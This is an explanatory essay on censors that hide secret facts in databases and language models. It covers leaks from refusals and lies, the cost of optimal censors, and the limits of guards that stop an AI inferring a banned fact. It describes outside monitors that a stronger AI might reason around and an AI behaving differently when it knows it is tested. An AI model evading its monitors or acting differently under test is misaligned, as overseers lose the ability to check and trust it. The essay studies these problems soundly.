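Some censors openly refuse to answer, and a user can learn from the refusal. Suppose the user already knows that Calder is on Project A and asks whether Calder is also on Project B. If the censor refuses only when the true answer is yes, anyone who knows this rule will take the refusal as a yes.

In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert solve this by making the censor also refuse when the true answer is no. The user loses a harmless answer but can no longer tell which answer the censor is hiding. A database with gaps can also answer "I don't know", which may be revealing too. Their censor for such databases therefore needs three extra conditions for refusing, and they show that fewer would not be enough.

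A general requirement covers all these cases. Let D be the actual data and Q any series of questions. For each secret, there must be some other possible data D′ in which the secret isn't true, such that

censor(Q, D) = censor(Q, D′).

The user then can't tell whether the answers came from D or D′, so a possible world stays open for the user, much as a ban on knowing p keeps one open for the AI. With the censor that hides B, D′ could be the same data without the record that puts Calder on B.

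The requirement rules out some censors that look safe. Suppose Calder is the only firm on either project. A more permissive censor confirms that Calder is on B and that some firm is on A, but won't confirm which. These answers don't entail the secret. But if the firm on A were not also on B, the censor would have had no reason to hide its name. A user who knows this can work out that the firm is on both projects.

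A system can leak a secret even if it cautiously gives only the answers that every optimal censor allows, where an optimal censor reveals as much as it can without breaking the ban. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that shares advertising data but wants to prevent anyone from learning both a person's name and her date of birth. One optimal censor reveals the name and another reveals the date. If a user asks whether her name is Ann or she was born on 3 May, both censors allow a "yes", so the system confirms the statement. But it confirms neither fact when the user asks about each separately. If the data contained only one of them, the system would have confirmed it, so the user can infer that both are true. To prevent this, the system can confirm an either/or statement only if it follows from the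 individual facts that all the optimal censors reveal.

Studer and Werner (2014), in *Censors for Boolean Description Logic*, show that a truthful censor can't keep every secret, withhold answers only when it must, and leave its secrets deniable all at once. Suppose it does the first two. If a user asks directly about a secret that is true, it refuses. If the secret isn't true, an honest answer does no harm, so it gives one. A refusal therefore confirms the secret. To leave the secret deniable, the censor has to refuse some questions it could have answered safely.

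A censor can also lie. Studer and Werner describe one that keeps every secret deniable and alters answers only when necessary. But in simpler databases, a censor that lies and never refuses can reach a point where any answer gives away a secret. Suppose it must hide whether a patient has cancer and whether he has HIV, and the user has learned that he has at least one of them. If the user asks whether he has cancer, "yes" reveals that secret and "no" implies that he has HIV. To avoid this, the censor has to keep the user from learning that the patient has at least one of the diseases, which is impossible if the user knew it from the start.

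In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Weibert describe a method that lies when a safe lie is available and otherwise refuses to answer. They also discuss secrets about what someone knows. In their example, Jim goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. He has to hide from his wife both the result and the fact that he knows it, since knowing it would show where he had been. An AI that replies "I'm not allowed to tell you who Wyatt's mother is" hides the answer but reveals that it may know it.

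### What the protection costs

It is easy to build one optimal censor. A program can go through the facts in alphabetical order and release each one that doesn't reveal a secret when combined with those already released. Changing the order gives a different optimal censor. Considering all the optimal censors at once is much harder. Cima and colleagues (2020) worked out the costs for a language designed for large collections of data:

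| What the system computes | How the work grows with the amount of data |
|---|---|
| Answers from one optimal censor | No faster than a fixed power of the amount of data |
| Answers that every optimal censor allows | coNP-complete |
| Answers from the best single censor that never goes beyond any optimal one | About as easy as an ordinary database query |

A fast method for a coNP-complete problem would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. The option in the last row is therefore the practical choice, although it withholds some answers that all the optimal censors would allow. In the Calder example, it hides both projects.

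These figures measure only the effect of adding data, with the policy and background rules held fixed. An AI with general knowledge has far more rules than a typical database, so the figures may understate how much computation a censor for such an AI would need.

Some versions of the problem have no general solution. Cuenca Grau and colleagues consider a censor that answers from an altered copy of the data, in which placeholders replace some of the names. If the background rules have the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", no program can always tell whether a best possible copy exists. The problem becomes manageable when every rule has only one premise and so does the policy. Under some further restrictions, there is then only one optimal censor, because the secret no longer depends on a combination of facts.

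### Censors for language models

The guarantees also depend on the censor knowing what the user knows. Biskup and Weibert start the log with the user's prior knowledge and add to it after each answer. A company that runs a chatbot can't do this reliably. One user may ask about Calder and Project A, another about Project B, and the two may then share their answers. Hiding the same fact from everyone prevents this leak, but doesn't help if a user has learned that fact from a newspaper.

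Language models also answer in free text, so one long reply can contain many facts. *Doc-PP* (2026) tests whether models obey an instruction to keep certain details of a document confidential, both when asked for those details directly and when asked for a summary in which they might mention them by accident. A full censor would also have to consider what a reader could work out from the details the model is allowed to give.

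Developers often enforce a ban on telling by training the model to refuse or give false answers on certain subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that asking such a model to judge its own answer is already a strong way to detect a false one, so the model can help a user find out which of its answers to distrust.

Strict refusals don't necessarily protect a secret. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, found no relation between how strictly a model refused direct requests and how well it resisted reworded ones. In Chinese, the models more often deflected requests, withholding help without openly refusing. A test that counts only open refusals would miss this.

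### Public facts and secret conclusions

Governments faced the same problem long before language models. From May 1964 to April 1967, the US nuclear weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They had to produce a credible weapon design without access to secrets. They could use published information and the laboratory's computers (Wellerstein, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, 2012).

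A State Department notice released by the National Security Archive says that three people, working part-time, reached a workable nuclear weapon design in about three years. Secrecy had therefore not kept the design from three capable people with no weapons experience. They didn't build a weapon, and getting the nuclear material was still the main obstacle to building one.

The government released part of the report in 1995 but withheld the whole list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Anyone could read the publications, but the list would have shown which ones to read.

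US classification rules allow for such cases. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the usual standard for secrecy and that no single item reveals. This stops officials from publishing the compilation, but the items stay public, and someone outside the government can put them together as the three physicists did. An AI that has read most published text already has many such items, so an equivalent rule would have to stop it from combining them.

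### An AI that must not draw the conclusion

Suppose an AI holds both facts about Xavier and the rule about husbands' children, and its designer forbids it to infer p, that Camila's child is Wyatt. A guard, which could be a separate program or part of the AI, has to recognise that the next step leads to p and stop the AI from taking it. Checking a conclusion after the AI has drawn it would be too late, because the AI would already have inferred p.

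The guard needs some description of p. Wu and colleagues' invented data covered 100 people, which allows 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible facts of the form "X's child is Y". A guard that blocks only the inference to "Camila's child is Wyatt" must behave differently from one that blocks only the inference to "Anna's child is Tom", so the guard needs at least 9,900 different settings to enforce whichever ban the designer chooses. Storing the chosen setting takes 14 binary digits, which identify the banned fact.

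The same counting argument applies if training makes the AI avoid inferring p without storing an explicit description of it, because training against p would have to leave the weights different from training against another fact. The description might be spread across the weights in a form that nobody can easily read, and the AI might be unable to put it into words. The argument shows only that something in the system has to depend on which fact the designer banned.

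In Biskup and Weibert's theory, a policy may include false statements, so users who see it can't conclude that everything on it is true. A designer could add decoys, such as "Anna's child is Wyatt" and "Beth's child is Wyatt". If the policy lists every woman in town as Wyatt's possible mother, it reveals nothing about Camila. But the guard then has to block inferences about all these women, even harmless ones such as that Anna is not his mother, because blocking only the true conclusion would reveal it.

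An AI that can read its own instructions has strong evidence for the banned fact p, unless the instructions also ban false statements as decoys. Designers rarely bother to ban false statements about a family, so "Never conclude that Camila is Wyatt's mother" suggests that she is. If the banned fact is a theorem, describing it also gives the AI a goal to work backwards from.

Storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the banned sentence would not hide the description. The fingerprint is a number that is easy to compute from the sentence but practically impossible to turn back into it, and the guard would compare the fingerprint of each new sentence with the stored one. But with only 9,900 candidates, anyone who has the guard can compute all their fingerprints in a moment and find the match. The fingerprint also changes completely if the AI rewords the sentence as "Wyatt is a child of Camila",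 so the guard would first have to put every sentence into a standard form.

### Why no guard can be exact

Even with a clear description of p, a guard can't always tell whether p follows from a set of premises. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can do this for every set of premises in first-order logic. The proof starts by supposing that there is an exact guard, a program that always stops and always says correctly whether a given conclusion follows:

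1. For any computer program, we can write premises that describe how it runs, so that the conclusion "this program eventually stops" follows from them exactly when the program does stop.
2. The guard could therefore tell us whether any program stops.
3. Use the guard to write a new program, which takes the text of any program and finds out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If it would stop, the new program runs forever. If it would run forever, the new program stops.
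4. Give the new program its own text. It stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is impossible. So there is no exact guard.

A guard that works through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of p if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. Biskup and Weibert point out this limit and assume that their database uses a logic without it.

A guard that has to decide in a reasonable time will sometimes have to act before it has determined whether a step leads to p. If it lets the step through, it will sometimes miss a route to p. If it blocks everything it hasn't proved safe, it will sometimes block harmless reasoning. The designer can choose which kind of mistake the guard makes, but can't avoid both in every case.

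This obstacle often doesn't apply, because many useful collections of facts don't need the full power of first-order logic. With a finite list of people and a fixed list of family rules, a program can derive every consequence and stop, so an exact guard for the Ross family is possible. If an AI can take at most n steps, its guard also has only finitely many derivations to check, though there can be far too many to check in practice. And if the AI publishes its intermediate results, a user can continue the derivation from where it stopped.

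### Moving the guard outside the AI

The designer could keep the description of p away from the AI by putting it in a separate program that reads the AI's reasoning and stops the AI when necessary. The whole system would still contain the description, but neither the AI nor a user who talks only to the AI could read it. This improves privacy if the company keeps the separate program on its own computers.

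The outside guard has to follow the AI's reasoning well enough to see where it is going. If the AI is the better reasoner, it may reach p by a route the guard doesn't recognise. The guard also can't stop a step it never sees, and some models can already combine two facts without writing anything down.

Interrupting the AI can also reveal the banned fact to it. Suppose the AI considers each woman in town as Wyatt's possible mother, and the guard interrupts it only when it gets to Camila. If the AI remembers the interruption, it can infer that Camila is his mother, as users infer the answer when a censor refuses only if the answer is yes. The guard therefore has to interrupt it for Anna and Beth as well, which in effect bans the whole topic of who Wyatt's mother is.

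### Banning a topic

A ban on working out who anyone's parents are doesn't mention Camila or Wyatt, so the AI can read the rule without learning anything about them. A guard can also enforce it without knowing which conclusions are true. But under this ban, the AI can't help with family trees, school records or inheritance.

Policies can be more selective without naming anyone. In Cima and colleagues' 2024 framework, a hospital can forbid the system to reveal that a particular patient was admitted unless it can also reveal that the patient has consented. Users can still learn that the hospital has patients. A similar rule for families could forbid the AI to say who a parent's child is unless the parent has agreed. If the AI won't say whether Wyatt is Camila's child, either he isn't or she hasn't agreed, and the user can't tell which.

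Topics have vague boundaries, and a ban on one tends to spread to related ones. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested the theory that censors mainly want to prevent collective action, and found that the models' refusals also covered political criticism. A ban on a topic can also be too narrow. The AI could refuse every question about parents but still answer separate questions about weddings and households, leaving the user to make the last inference.

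### Preferring not to look

An AI might instead have a preference against finding something out. People sometimes decide not to open the results of a genetic test, or ask their friends not to tell them how a film ends. They can know which question they want to leave unanswered without knowing the answer. An AI could also avoid the question "Who is Wyatt's mother?" without any description that singles out Camila. This is the best reply to the argument that a guard must identify the banned fact, because describing a question takes less information than describing its answer.

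The preference works well when finding out takes a deliberate act, such as searching a birth register or running a long calculation, but badly when the answer is one easy inference away. An AI that reads Wyatt's birth notice to check the spelling of his name may connect the notice with Camila's wedding before considering whether to do so. A model that combined the two facts during training would have the answer before the preference could prevent it.

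Naming the question an AI should avoid can also give it information. An AI instructed to "avoid finding out whether you are being tested" learns that it may be in a test. The AI's preference for not finding out also has to outweigh its other aims, since the answer may help it complete a task.

### Forbidding only the use

Finally, the designer could let the AI know p and forbid it to act on p. The designer then doesn't have to describe p without revealing it, because the AI is allowed to know it. We can define this ban by applying the requirement for censors to actions instead of answers. The AI must do exactly what it would have done if p had been false and everything else relevant had stayed the same.

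For the school's mailing list, the test is whether the AI would still have included Camila if she weren't Wyatt's mother. If the school asked it to write to every adult at each pupil's address, the AI would have included her anyway, so including her complies with the ban. If the school asked for mothers only, the AI must leave her out. But anyone who sees that the list has a mother for every other pupil will wonder why Wyatt's is missing.

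Deciding what "everything else relevant" covers is hard. If Camila weren't Wyatt's mother, she might never have moved to his address or collected him from school. A strict ban would require the AI to ignore those facts too, while a lenient one would let it use them as substitutes for p. Testers can compare the AI's actions in pairs of invented cases that differ only in the banned fact, but they have to choose which other facts to hold fixed.

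A ban on using a fact works better for privacy than for tests of the AI. A company can check whether an assistant used a customer's family details, and correct it if it did. If the banned fact is "I am being tested now", the designer is relying on the AI to behave as it would if nobody were testing it. An AI with good aims might do so, but one with bad aims has a strong reason to break the rule, and the test was meant to find out which kind of AI it is.
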